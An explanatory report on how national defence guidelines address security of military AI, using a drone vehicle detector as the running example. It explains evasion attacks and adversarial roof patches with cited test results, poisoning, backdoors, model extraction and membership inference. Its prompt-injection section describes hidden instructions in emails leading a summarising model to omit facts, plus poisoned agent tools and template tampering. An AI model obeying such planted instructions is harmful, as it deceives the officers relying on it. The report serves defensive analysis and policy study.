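# Protecting military AI from hacking and manipulation: what national defence guidelines require

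## Military AI and the documents that govern it

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that an armed force uses for tasks that normally require human intelligence. Its uses go well beyond weapons. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) lists uses such as fusing intelligence data, advising commanders, running payroll and accounting, and choosing whom to promote. Much of military AI now relies on machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Japan's Ministry of Defense defines AI as machine-learning software in its *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development*.

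An opponent who can interfere with those numbers, the data behind them or the program's inputs can cause the program to make mistakes when its owners most depend on it. Since 2020 defence ministries have published principles, strategies, directives and guides on military AI, and most of these call for secure systems. How much protection a document provides depends a good deal on whom it binds, which is hard to tell from its title.

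### A model that finds vehicles

Some military AI programs search surveillance drone video for vehicles and pass what they find to a human operator. When the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) adopted ethical principles for AI, Fortune's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) gave systems that scan aerial imagery for targets as the example. Tech Policy Press describes a larger system of this kind, the Maven Smart System, which the US Army uses to analyse satellite imagery, drone footage and other sensor data. The company Palantir owns it and licenses it to the Army.

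To build the vehicle detector, engineers cut old footage into still frames, and people draw a box around every vehicle and label it as a truck, car or tank. These labelled frames are the training data. The model is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the first boxes the model draws are nonsense. A training program compares the model's boxes with the human ones and computes one number from the difference, the loss, which is large when the model is badly wrong. It then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts the weight in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. After many thousands of rounds, the loss stops falling. The engineers then freeze the weights and test the model on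 frames kept out of training, because a model can do well on familiar frames by, in effect, memorising them.

The model learns what a truck looks like without anyone writing out a description. What it learns is spread across its weights, so an engineer who opens the file sees only numbers. A file that a saboteur has altered looks much like an unaltered one.

In use, the camera captures a frame, a radio link carries it to a ground station, and software there runs the model on it. The model outputs boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. The software discards every box that scores below a threshold, say 0.6, and shows the rest to the operator, who would therefore not see a truck that scores 0.58. With a lower threshold, the operator would see that truck, along with more rocks and sheds that the model mistook for trucks.

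An opponent can attack this system at several points, some of them long before the drone flies. Many people, often contractors, handle the training footage and labels, and any of them could insert bad frames or wrong labels. The weights are a file that an attacker can copy or change. The software around the model includes code from outside suppliers and the threshold setting, and anyone who can raise the threshold from 0.6 to 0.99 can effectively disable the detector without touching the model. If the chips that run the model are on the drone itself, an enemy who shoots it down can gain physical access to them.

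Once the drone is in the air, anyone on the ground can interfere with its sensor using paint, netting or a bright light. Opponents can also jam the network, eavesdrop on it or send it false signals. The operator is part of the system too. Steene and Jenks describe automation bias, the habit of over-trusting a machine and agreeing with it by reflex. An operator with that habit adds no protection, because an opponent who fools the model also fools the operator.

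### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually have three aims in protecting information. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read it, integrity means that nobody has changed it without authority, and availability means that people can get it when they need it.

For the vehicle detector, confidentiality covers the training footage, the model weights and the list of detections, as well as the live video. The training footage reveals where drones have flown and how sharp their cameras are. An opponent who steals the weights can test camouflage patterns in private until one brings a truck's score below the detection threshold, then use that pattern when sending the truck out. The list of detections would show the opponent which of their vehicles the drone had already seen.

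Integrity requires that every frame, label, weight and detection stays as its authorised maker left it. Relabelling tanks as buses in the training data breaches it, as does shifting a detection's coordinates on their way to the operator. Engineers can check a stored file by computing a short fingerprint from its contents and comparing it with one they recorded earlier, since a change to a single weight changes the fingerprint. But if the model was trained on false labels, its fingerprint will still match, so this check won't reveal the problem.

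Availability fails when a jammer cuts the link, the ground station crashes, or the boxes arrive a minute late, after the truck has gone.

Some attacks do not fit neatly under confidentiality, integrity and availability. If an enemy paints a truck so that the model mistakes it for a shed, the enemy has stolen nothing and changed no file, and the frame accurately shows a painted truck. All three aims are intact by the ordinary test, yet the operator still sees an empty road. These aims were designed for systems that do what their programmers told them to do. A machine-learning model also needs robustness, meaning that its performance holds up when someone disturbs its inputs. An opponent might also scatter cheap decoys until the operator, tired of false alarms, switches off a detector that had been available throughout.

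The aims can also conflict. A drone that erases its model weights when it loses contact keeps them from an enemy who finds the wreck, but it is also useless if contact returns ten seconds later.

### Seven kinds of document and their force

If a supplier delivers the vehicle detector without checking whether anyone had altered the training labels, the consequences depend on which document required that check.

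Breaking a commitment that appears only in a political declaration has no legal consequences. Governments endorse a declaration to state how they intend to behave, and a government that falls short risks criticism from the others and perhaps from its own parliament.

Defence ministries issue ethical principles for their own people. The Pentagon's five, adopted on 24 February 2020, require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and the U.S. Army described them as a guide for all the services. Such principles name qualities a system should have but usually leave open who checks for them, how, and by what date, so even establishing a breach is hard. The Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, is now in a "historical collection" on its website, with a warning that some of the information there may be outdated. Archiving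 the page does little to suggest that the current leadership gives the principles much prominence, though it does not repeal them.

A strategy sets out a ministry's priorities. It takes effect through the budgets and orders that follow, and new leadership can replace it without breaking any rule. For example, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and sets no limit on use beyond "any lawful use", according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Security fared better than the other older terms. Lawfare reports that in the same month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made secure use a core part of the department's definition of responsible AI.

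An internal directive is an order to staff. The clearest example is the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), where "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks recommended practice. All ministry staff must apply it in every phase of a system's life. AGORA's online archive of AI laws and policies reproduces the full text as *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* (2024). The directive's list of what is in scope begins with object-detection software for surveillance, so it would clearly cover the vehicle detector. A team that ignores a "must" answers to its superiors, but an outsider cannot normally sue over it.

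Even so, the British directive's "must" requirements are somewhat flexible. In its cover note, the ministry describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools are still in development. It asks teams that fall short to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. A team that cannot meet a requirement may tailor it, provided that it assesses and manages the extra risk.

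The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) require an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, to answer for each AI capability at each stage of its life. Staff must document every handover between officers. The department sets no penalty of its own for a breach, but points to scrutiny by parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General, who can criticise it publicly but cannot shut down its AI systems.

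Although Japan's 2025 document is called a "guideline", the defence ministry expects those who run research and development projects to comply with it, and a project that fails the legal and policy review is cancelled immediately. On this point it is stricter than the British directive. But the power to cancel covers only projects that would break the law and lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement. Security is covered in a later technical review, which the ministry reserves for high-risk systems. A system counts as low-risk if its AI output does not affect anything with destructive capability, so a vehicle detector that feeds only an operator's screen on an unarmed drone would probably count as low-risk, while the same model wired to a missile would not. The Japan News' *Defense Ministry Eyes AI-Equipped Anti-Ship Missiles for Communication to Boost Deterrence* (2025) reports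 that the ministry will use its risk guidelines to review a project for anti-ship missiles that share information in flight and change course together.

Technical guidance explains how to carry out a directive. The UK Ministry of Defence plans to provide such guidance in Part 2 of JSP 936, whose early tools include a template for describing a model and sets of questions for checking one. Ignoring guidance is not in itself a breach, but it makes it harder for a team to show that it met the directive.

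A statute binds whomever the legislature names, which is often a minister rather than the people who build or use the system. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the yearly US defence policy law, places its duty on the Secretary of Defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, section 1512 requires a cybersecurity and governance policy for all AI that the department uses, covering risks such as counterfeit parts and corrupted training data. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gives the deadline as 180 days after the law passed on 18 December 2025, or mid-June 2026, but this comes from a machine-generated summary that no editor has yet reviewed. Congress can summon officials and withhold money if the secretary misses such a deadline, but the supplier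 with the unchecked labels has not breached section 1512.

A defence ministry generally needs a contract clause to bind a supplier to its requirements. The US Army cannot give orders to Palantir's engineers, for example, but it can hold the company to its contract. The UK ministry calls the fulfilment of JSP 936 a "shared endeavour" with its suppliers, but this does not oblige a company to do anything until it is written into an agreement. Section 1513 of the US act is meant to address this gap. Ferraro, a lawyer at the firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as an order to the Pentagon to build a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI that it acquires, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) adds that the department must weigh the costs of the requirements against their benefits. Once such a requirement is in a contract, the buyer has the usual commercial remedies for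 a breach and can withhold payment, insist on repairs, end the contract or claim damages.

All seven kinds of document leave older law in place. Australia, for instance, must still review the legality of every new weapon under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, whatever its AI policy contains.

### The Political Declaration

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the document most of these governments share, and it is among the weakest in law. The United States drafted it and presented it on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) dates the version now in use to 9 November of that year. That version contains ten measures, each phrased as something states "should"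 do, and a shorter set of commitments, including commitments to carry out the measures and to publish appropriate information about doing so.

Much of the text comes from American policy. Jenks and Steene, a Pentagon adviser who worked on the text, acknowledge that the measure on bias comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's 2020 principles. The measure on documentation appears to have the same origin, since its wording closely follows the "traceable" principle in the department's *A Closer Look*. Both men also say that the text is not legally binding and neither changes nor adds to any state's duties under international law.

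By 1 November 2023, 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. Within two weeks, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that 45 had done so, and that China was not among them. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) counts 54 endorsing states by the first plenary meeting in March 2024, where they planned three working groups. Japan's ministry gives a total of 58 for December 2024. Just Security reports that the process stopped after the American administration changed.

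The Declaration's remaining force comes from the individual defence ministries that have adopted it. Australia's department presents its 2026 policy as implementing the Declaration, so what the Declaration says states "should" do becomes an instruction to the department's own staff. Japan's ministry goes further than the Declaration's drafters, writing that endorsing states "are required to implement" the measures even though the text is not legally binding. Where a government has put the measures into its own orders, they can still apply if the United States stops holding meetings on the Declaration.

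The Declaration is separate from the documents that the REAIM summits produced, although both began in The Hague in the same week. Support for the summit texts has fallen since 2024. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, counts more than 50 countries behind the 2023 text, more than 60 behind the 2024 text, and 40 behind the "Pathways to Action" from A Coruña in February 2026. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, including South Korea, France, Japan, Australia and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, China or India. China did attend, and Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that its delegate set out a concept of "human-centered" military AI.

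### The main documents

The newest national text is Japan's Defence AI Vision, which replaces a basic policy from July 2024. The Defence Ministry issued it on 27 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role*. It is intended for ministry staff and members of the Self-Defense Forces, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI Guidelines at End-Nov*, so it covers the people who will operate AI, while the 2025 guideline covers those who develop it. France's entry in the table is an ethics committee's opinion, so it is advisory.

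| Document | Date | Issuer | Force | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ethical Principles | February 2020 | U.S. Department of Defense | Ethical principles | Pentagon personnel |
| Opinion on autonomy in lethal weapon systems | 2021 | French Military Ethics Committee | Advice | Nobody |
| NATO AI strategy | 2021, revised 2024 | NATO member governments | Strategy, political commitment | Member governments, politically |
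| Ambitious, Safe, Responsible | 2022 | UK Ministry of Defence | Policy statement | The ministry |
| Political Declaration | 2023 | United States and endorsing states | Political declaration | Endorsing states, politically |
| JSP 936, Part 1 | November 2024 | UK Ministry of Defence | Internal directive | All ministry staff |
| Guideline for AI research and development | 2025 | Japan's Ministry of Defense | Internal guideline | Those running its development projects |
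| Defense Authorization Act, sections 1512 and 1513 | December 2025 | US Congress | Statute | Secretary of Defense; suppliers through contracts |
| AI strategy of the Department of War | January 2026 | The Pentagon | Strategy | The Pentagon |
| Pathways to Action | February 2026 | REAIM summit | Political declaration | Endorsing states, politically |
| Policy Settings for Responsible Use of AI | March 2026 | Australian Department of Defence | Internal policy | The department, the armed forces and the Submarine Agency |
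| Defence AI Vision | November 2026 | Japan's Ministry of Defense | Basic policy | Ministry staff and Self-Defense Forces |

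## What adversarial manipulation is

Adversarial manipulation means deliberately causing a model to give wrong or harmful outputs through its inputs, its training data or its weights. Section 1512 of the US act requires a policy that covers corrupted training data, which is one means of such manipulation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current taxonomy of these attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker can reach and already knows. NIST offers the taxonomy as voluntary guidance.

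*ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue from the non-profit American research organisation MITRE, groups attackers' techniques under sixteen aims, from reconnaissance to final impact. It also rates the maturity of each technique, from lowest to highest, as feasible, demonstrated or realized.

### What the attacker must reach

| Attack | What the attacker must reach | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
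| Evasion | The input, or the scene in front of the sensor | A wrong output on that input |
| Poisoning | The training data, the labels or the training process | A model that is flawed from the start |
| Backdoor | The training data or code, and later the input | An error that the attacker can switch on |
| Model extraction | The model's outputs, through repeated queries | A working copy to study |
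| Inference of training data | The model's outputs, usually with their scores | Knowledge of what the owner collected |
| Prompt injection | Any text that a language model will read | Influence over what the model writes or does |

Evasion needs the least access, because the enemy already controls the truck that the vehicle detector is looking for. Poisoning requires access to the footage or the labels, perhaps through a contractor, and has to happen before the engineers freeze the weights. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular symbol on a truck's roof. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the research literature that need control of both the training data and the later input. In this example, the symbol has to be added to the training frames and later painted on the truck. Altering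 the training code is another way to attack the model, and is a particular risk if the owner pays an outside company to do the training.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its weights, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Researchers study white-box attacks partly because they show the worst case, so a white-box success rate is weak evidence of what an enemy without the weights could do.

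*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), an advisory annex by a working group of the EU's European Defence Agency, gives defence ministries in Europe a shorter list of three strategies: evasion, poisoning and "oracle" attacks, in which someone queries a model to learn about it or its training data. It describes the likely damage from each and some remedies. For an oracle attack, the damage listed is the enemy's ability to degrade performance at a chosen moment. The attack itself only gathers information, but an enemy who uses that information to copy the model can rehearse on the copy. The list omits prompt injection, probably because the group was mainly concerned with vision models.

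### How a small change can reverse a decision

Evasion has a simple formal statement. Let x be an image, y the correct answer, f the model and L the loss used in training. The attacker looks for the change δ that

maximises L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i,

where ε is the largest change allowed to any one pixel. Whereas training adjusts the weights to lower this loss, the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it. The limit ε is there because an attacker with no limit could replace the photograph of a truck with one of an empty field, and a model that then found no truck would be right.

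Suppose a simple detector multiplies the brightness of each of an image's 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight. It adds up the results and reports a truck if the total is above zero. The weights have an average size of 0.01, ignoring their signs. One frame scores +1.5, so the detector reports a truck. An attacker then changes every pixel by 0.02, darkening those with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights. Every change lowers the score, by an average of 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. Together, the 10,000 changes lower it by 2.0, to −0.5, so the detector no longer reports a truck. Few people would notice a change of 0.02, which is about five steps on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

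Random noise of the same strength would have almost no effect. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.01 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift in the output is 0.02 × 0.01 × √10,000, or 0.02. The attacker's shift is a hundred times larger. A model can therefore pass every test with grainy or badly lit images and still fail against an opponent. The ratio between the two shifts is the square root of the number of pixels, so in this example a higher-resolution camera increases the attacker's advantage over random noise.

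In this example the attacker needs only the sign of each weight. Real detectors are harder to attack because the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so the attacker has to recalculate the best direction for each image, often in several small steps. That calculation requires the weights, but an attacker without them can estimate the direction by submitting many slightly different images. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also build a substitute model and find an image that fools it. The same image often fools the real model too, since models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between their categories.

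### Why physical attackers use patches

The crew of a truck cannot adjust 10,000 pixels by 0.02 each, because they have no access to the image file, do not know where in the frame the truck will appear, and do not control the road and trees that fill most of the frame. But they can change the truck's own surface as much as they like. In the linear example, a patch that shifts each pixel it covers by 0.5 in the worst direction needs to cover only 400 of the 10,000 pixels to lower the score by the same 2.0.

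The patch then has to work from every likely height and angle and in different light, so its designer looks for the pattern that raises the average loss across many simulated views. Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and distance removes detail. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, used images in which each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a decal two metres wide was about 36 pixels across. Their pattern was 256 elements wide, or about seven elements per pixel, and the camera would have blurred away any texture finer than a pixel.

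The European Defence Agency's working group describes evasion as a small change that leaves the input looking normal to a human. A bright sheet placed on a truck's roof to fool a detector would not count, because a person could easily see it. MITRE's entry is more useful for military purposes because it allows that human perception may not matter to the attacker. If the detector's software shows the operator only what the model has found, the operator may never see the sheet.

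### Tests on aerial images

Two recent experiments tried patches against models that look for vehicles from above, first on a computer and then with printed copies.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. They trained YOLOv3, an older but widely used detector, to find cars in overhead photographs, then designed patches to lower its confidence that a vehicle was present. When they digitally inserted a patch on car roofs, the detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, fell from 56.22% to 5.98%.

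Woo and Lee also tried a random pattern in the same place, and accuracy fell to 20.01%. Simply covering part of the roof therefore accounted for about 36 of the 50 points of accuracy that the detector lost. Woo and Lee nevertheless attribute the drop mainly to the optimised pattern. Their measure of confidence supports this, since the optimised patch cut it by 72.59% on average and the random one by 29.06%.

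The physical results come from three cars carrying printed roof sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, filmed by cameras roughly 40 and 60 metres up. On a side street, the detector's confidence fell to between 0.197 and 0.343 of its usual average. In a car park, it fell to only 0.746 of that average in one condition. If a car normally scored 0.9 and the detection threshold were 0.6, the sheet would have hidden the car on the street, but in that car-park condition the car would have scored 0.67 and stayed on the operator's screen. The caption to these results cites an earlier study, so the measurements may not be new. Strips placed on the ground around the car reduced confidence the most in digital tests, by 85.51%, but did worse than the roof sheets outdoors.

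Shrestha and colleagues tested a harder attack, in which a single decal, in colours that one particular printer could produce, had to work on every vehicle from every height and angle. In simulated scenes, they compared it with a control of the same size. On four detectors, the decal's success rate was never more than 2.6 percentage points above the control's. Segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, sometimes did worse. On one of them, the decal succeeded in 69.1% of 68 cases when the camera was almost directly overhead at 19 to 30 metres, and in 3.6% of 55 cases at 50 to 63 metres. These figures come from only three test vehicles. Height probably matters because the decal fills fewer pixels when the camera is higher. If so, a stronger lens would restore some of the decal's effect.

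In one comparison, Shrestha and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often when the decal wasn't designed for a specific image. When they designed a separate decal for each of 24 frames, all 24 attacks succeeded. The single all-purpose decal succeeded on 41.7% of the same frames. An enemy who paints a truck days before a drone photographs it doesn't know which frame the drone will take, and so has to use something like the all-purpose decal.

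The team detected no effect when they printed decals and photographed them. But the trial was too small to rule out a success rate as high as 13.3%, which is above the 12.1% that the simulation had predicted. Shrestha and colleagues cite earlier printed trials with conflicting results. One team's patches fooled an overhead detector, while another team found the attack substantially harder than earlier work had suggested. All of these results come from research models, mostly detecting ordinary vehicles in colour images. A military detector that also uses infrared or radar might hold up better, or it might have unpublished weaknesses of its own.

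Real attackers may not need optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Among them, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which fraudsters had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. MITRE likewise rates manual modification of inputs as "realized", but optimisation with full access to the model only as "demonstrated".

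### Copying a model and probing its training data

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many inputs, records its answers, and uses those answers as labels to train a second model that behaves much like the first. This is different from stealing the weights file, which is ordinary theft. MITRE rates the technique as realized and mentions avoiding the fees of commercial AI services as one motive.

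The public cannot normally query a military detector, so the enemy would first need a way to do so. Recovering a working drone would provide one, and so might buying a civilian product from the same supplier with a similar model inside. A copy built from those queries would then turn a black-box problem into something close to a white-box one. MITRE notes that an attacker can check an attack once and then use it against many devices that run the same model. This should concern any force that installs one detector across a fleet of drones.

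Attackers can also use queries to learn about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker has a particular image and wants to know whether it was in the training set. A model is often more confident about images it was trained on, so an unusually high score is a clue. If the vehicle detector gave such a score to an image of a certain depot, that would suggest a drone had once filmed the depot. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to recover the training images themselves. MITRE rates both techniques as "feasible", its lowest level. Vassilev and colleagues explain that encrypting the data during training does not remove the risk, because the leak comes from the finished model's answers.

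### Prompt injection

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack with no close equivalent in a vehicle detector. An attacker hides instructions in material the model is given to read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. This works because the model receives the user's request and any accompanying documents as one stretch of text, and cannot reliably tell which sentences are instructions to follow. If an intelligence officer asks a model to summarise captured emails, an attacker could have hidden an instruction in one of them to leave out every mention of a certain bridge.

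In this indirect form of attack, the attacker needs no access to the model, the network or the user's account, only a good chance that the model will read the planted text. Vassilev and colleagues list the attack under three kinds of harm: stopping a system from working, corrupting its answers and leaking private information. The risk is greater when the model is an agent, meaning that it can use tools such as a web browser, a mail program or a command line, because it can act on a planted instruction before anyone reads its answer.

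Developers can download thousands of tools for AI agents from public sites, and MITRE records that attackers have already used a poisoned one to take private data from its users. The entry dates from March 2026 and has the top rating, "realized". A poisoned tool can contain instructions for the model to read or ordinary malicious code. The incident therefore shows that agents are exposed through their tools, but not how often planted instructions succeed. MITRE gives its lowest rating, "feasible", to injected text that sends an agent into expensive, pointless loops of work.

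In July 2026 MITRE added a technique that gets around one of the simplest integrity checks, which is to compare fingerprints of a model's weights. Some files contain both the weights and a template that arranges the text before the model receives it. An attacker who edits the template can insert hidden instructions into every later request without changing the weights. The fingerprint of the weights would still match, so engineers have to fingerprint the whole package. MITRE rates this technique as demonstrated.

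### Intrusion, jamming, error and drift

An operator whose screen shows an empty road cannot tell from the screen why it looks empty. If the display is wrong, it helps to ask whether somebody caused the error deliberately and whether it came from what the model had learned.

A hacker who disables the detector by raising its threshold means harm but leaves the model unchanged, so this is tampering with ordinary software. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding computer systems to conventional cybersecurity for the same reason. An intrusion can still be a means of manipulation, as when a hacker breaks into a server and rewrites the model's weights. Jamming usually isn't adversarial manipulation, because the model has no frame to misjudge if the video link is dead. Shining a light into the lens to put a misleading pattern into the picture, however, would be evasion.

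Natural error occurs without anyone intending it. Snow on a truck's roof can lower its score just as a patch can, and the NIST taxonomy also does not cover accidental flaws of this kind. Drift is a gradual decline in the model's ability to recognise objects as the world changes after training, for example because the enemy has bought new trucks. The European Defence Agency's working group treats drift as a separate risk and recommends monitoring and retraining. It also lists hardware failure separately, since this can delay, repeat or corrupt data, and gives spare equipment as a remedy.

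An error rate measured in testing may not hold when someone attacks the system. If a detector misses 5% of trucks in a fair test, it should miss about 5% in use, as long as conditions are similar and nobody interferes. But an opponent who discovers what the missed trucks have in common can give every truck that feature, which makes the 5% figure a poor guide to how many the detector will miss.

It may take a long time to find out which of these has happened. If the enemy changes its trucks because it has learned which ones the model was trained on, the result looks the same as drift. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* is a foresight study by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. It warns that as these systems become more complex, foreign interference will be hard to distinguish from system failure.

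### Decoys and camouflage

Armies hid vehicles and built fake ones long before anyone trained a model to detect them. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions names camouflage and decoys as examples of lawful ruses of war. A soldier who throws a net over a truck to hide it from a drone is deliberately changing a model's input. If that counts as adversarial manipulation, the term covers much of ordinary fieldcraft.

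One way to tell adversarial manipulation from ordinary camouflage and decoys is to show the same image to a careful person. If a net hides a truck well, the person sees no truck either, and "no truck" is a fair reading of the picture. An inflatable tank also fools both the person and the model. If the truck has a patch on its roof, the person sees a truck with an odd sticker on it, and only the model misreads the image. The patch exploits something the model learned, rather than the limits of the camera, as the net and the inflatable tank do.

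This distinction does not always hold. A designer might test paint schemes against a stolen copy of the model and choose one that also makes the truck a little harder for people to see. In Woo and Lee's experiment, the random pattern left the car's outline easy enough to see but still removed most of the detector's accuracy. Somebody who put a sheet with that pattern on a roof to keep the rain out would cause the same error with no hostile purpose. Whether it is manipulation then depends on the person's intention, which a drone's images do not show.

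The same law seems to apply whether the deception targets a person or a program. A patch that only hides a truck looks like a lawful ruse. A pattern that caused a model to classify an armoured vehicle as an ambulance would be more doubtful, because Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely inviting them to believe that the law protects someone. Lawyers could disagree about whether a pattern processed only by a model invites an enemy to believe anything. The legal answer changes little for engineers, because an enemy may use lawful tricks and the detector has to cope with them.

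### Whether the vulnerability is new

The Atlantic Council argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. It sees a difference in the consequences, because forces that rely on AI have more to lose when someone interferes with it. MITRE argues instead that AI adds ways into a system beyond those of traditional cyberattacks. Researchers who find a flaw in conventional software normally give its maker time to release a fix before they publish. *Why would AI/ML and Data be targeted?*, an unedited draft chapter on a personal website, says that no such practice is yet established for machine-learning models.

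Much of the Atlantic Council's case is sound. Its list of attacks includes stealing model weights by espionage, blinding sensors, cutting data links and damaging data centres. Nearly all of these would be familiar to a security officer from the 1990s, who would treat stolen weights as stolen files. Fooling a program through its inputs isn't new either. Vassilev and colleagues trace early work on evasion to 1988, and by 2004 researchers had shown how to get past the linear models in spam filters. Outside computing, pilots have long released flares to draw heat-seeking missiles away, which deceives a machine without breaking into it.

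The argument is weaker on where the fault lies, because the kind of flaw is different even if the attacker's aims are old. When a crafted input crashes an ordinary program, an engineer can usually find the line of code that didn't do what its author intended. But when a patch hides a truck, every line has run correctly, and there may be no faulty one to find. Access rules don't help much either, because the attacker hasn't gained access to anything.

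Engineers can try to correct such a flaw, but they have to retrain the detector rather than patch it like a software bug. In the linear example, shrinking every weight by a quarter would not protect the detector. The attacker's shift would drop from 2.0 to 1.5, but the truck's score would also drop, from 1.5 to 1.125 (assuming that the score is just the weighted sum), so the attack would still work. The detector needs a different pattern of weights, one that relies on different features of the image. Engineers can include manipulated images with correct labels in the new training set, though this usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and a later attack may still get through.

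A ministry can respond to a flaw in a model by replacing the model, adding a second sensor, or taking away an agent's permission to send mail, so "cannot be patched" is too strong if it means that nothing can be done. If the weakness is in the software around the model, such as a file format that lets a downloaded model run hidden code, an ordinary fix may be enough. Conventional systems can be slow to repair too, especially when the fault is in hardware. But a learned flaw has no small, local correction that removes it and leaves everything else as it was.

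The Atlantic Council also concludes that people are more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, based on expert interviews, a workshop and scenarios. It is plausible for stolen weights, since deceiving one engineer by email may be easier than any technical attack. But it has little bearing on the roof patch, which works even if the drone's owner makes no mistake. A ministry that relied only on its existing rules for passwords, networks and staff training would make the weights harder to steal, but anyone who already had a working pattern could fool the detector as easily as before.

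## Security as a duty in responsible-AI guidelines

A defence ministry that wants its AI protected from painted patches meant to fool it, as well as from stolen passwords, has to require both kinds of protection. Most ministries ask for "security" in the same sentence as safety, reliability or robustness. An engineer can achieve any one of these properties without the others, and each needs a different test, even though the words overlap in ordinary speech.

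### Four qualities that can fail separately

Security is protection against deliberate interference, including theft. The UK Ministry of Defence directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), defines safety as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, a definition taken from one of the ministry's engineering standards. Reliability means that a system does its job correctly, within an agreed error rate, in the conditions its designers planned for. Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when its inputs are disturbed, whether by chance or by an opponent.

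Suppose the specification for the vehicle detector allows it to miss 5% of trucks in clear weather. If it misses 15% because the engineers trained it on too few kinds of truck, it is unreliable. It may still be robust if its miss rate stays at 15% in rain. Nobody has interfered with it, and nobody comes to harm if its operators know its limits and check the road themselves.

A detector that misses 5% of trucks in clear weather and 60% in fog meets its specification but isn't robust. It remains safe if the crew switches it off in fog, and no opponent is involved.

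If a contractor copies an object detector's weights and sells them, security has failed, but the detector works exactly as well as before. The buyer may later use the weights to design a patch that fools it.

A system can be unsafe even when every detection is right. For example, engineers might connect the detector to the drone's autopilot so that the drone descends for a closer look whenever a score passes 0.6. The drone could then correctly detect a truck, descend as intended, hit a power line and injure people below.

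A roof patch is harder to classify. It is a security problem because the enemy is interfering deliberately, but an engineer would measure the damage as a loss of robustness. A team that thinks of robustness as coping with bad weather will test with random noise, which barely changed the score in the linear example. That team could report that its detector is robust even though any painted truck could defeat it.

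### How the guidelines combine them

The Pentagon's 2020 "reliable" principle requires AI to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested for safety, security and effectiveness within those uses. It treats security as one part of reliability and does not mention robustness. NATO's 2021 "reliability" principle is nearly identical but has "robustness" in place of "effectiveness". The NATO wording is slightly better for security, because a detector can be effective on a test range and still fail against an opponent.

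The Political Declaration splits the American principle into two measures, which Japan's Ministry of Defense reprints in its 2025 guideline. One covers well-defined uses. The other requires "appropriate and rigorous" testing and assurance of safety, security and effectiveness across a system's whole life. The Declaration doesn't settle whether a system's well-defined uses include operating under hostile acts. A supplier could argue that it built its detector to find ordinary trucks, so a truck with an adversarial patch is outside the defined use. A ministry could reply that finding enemy trucks always includes finding those whose crews are trying to hide them. The ministry has the better argument, but it would be wise to state in the specification that the defined use includes such trucks.

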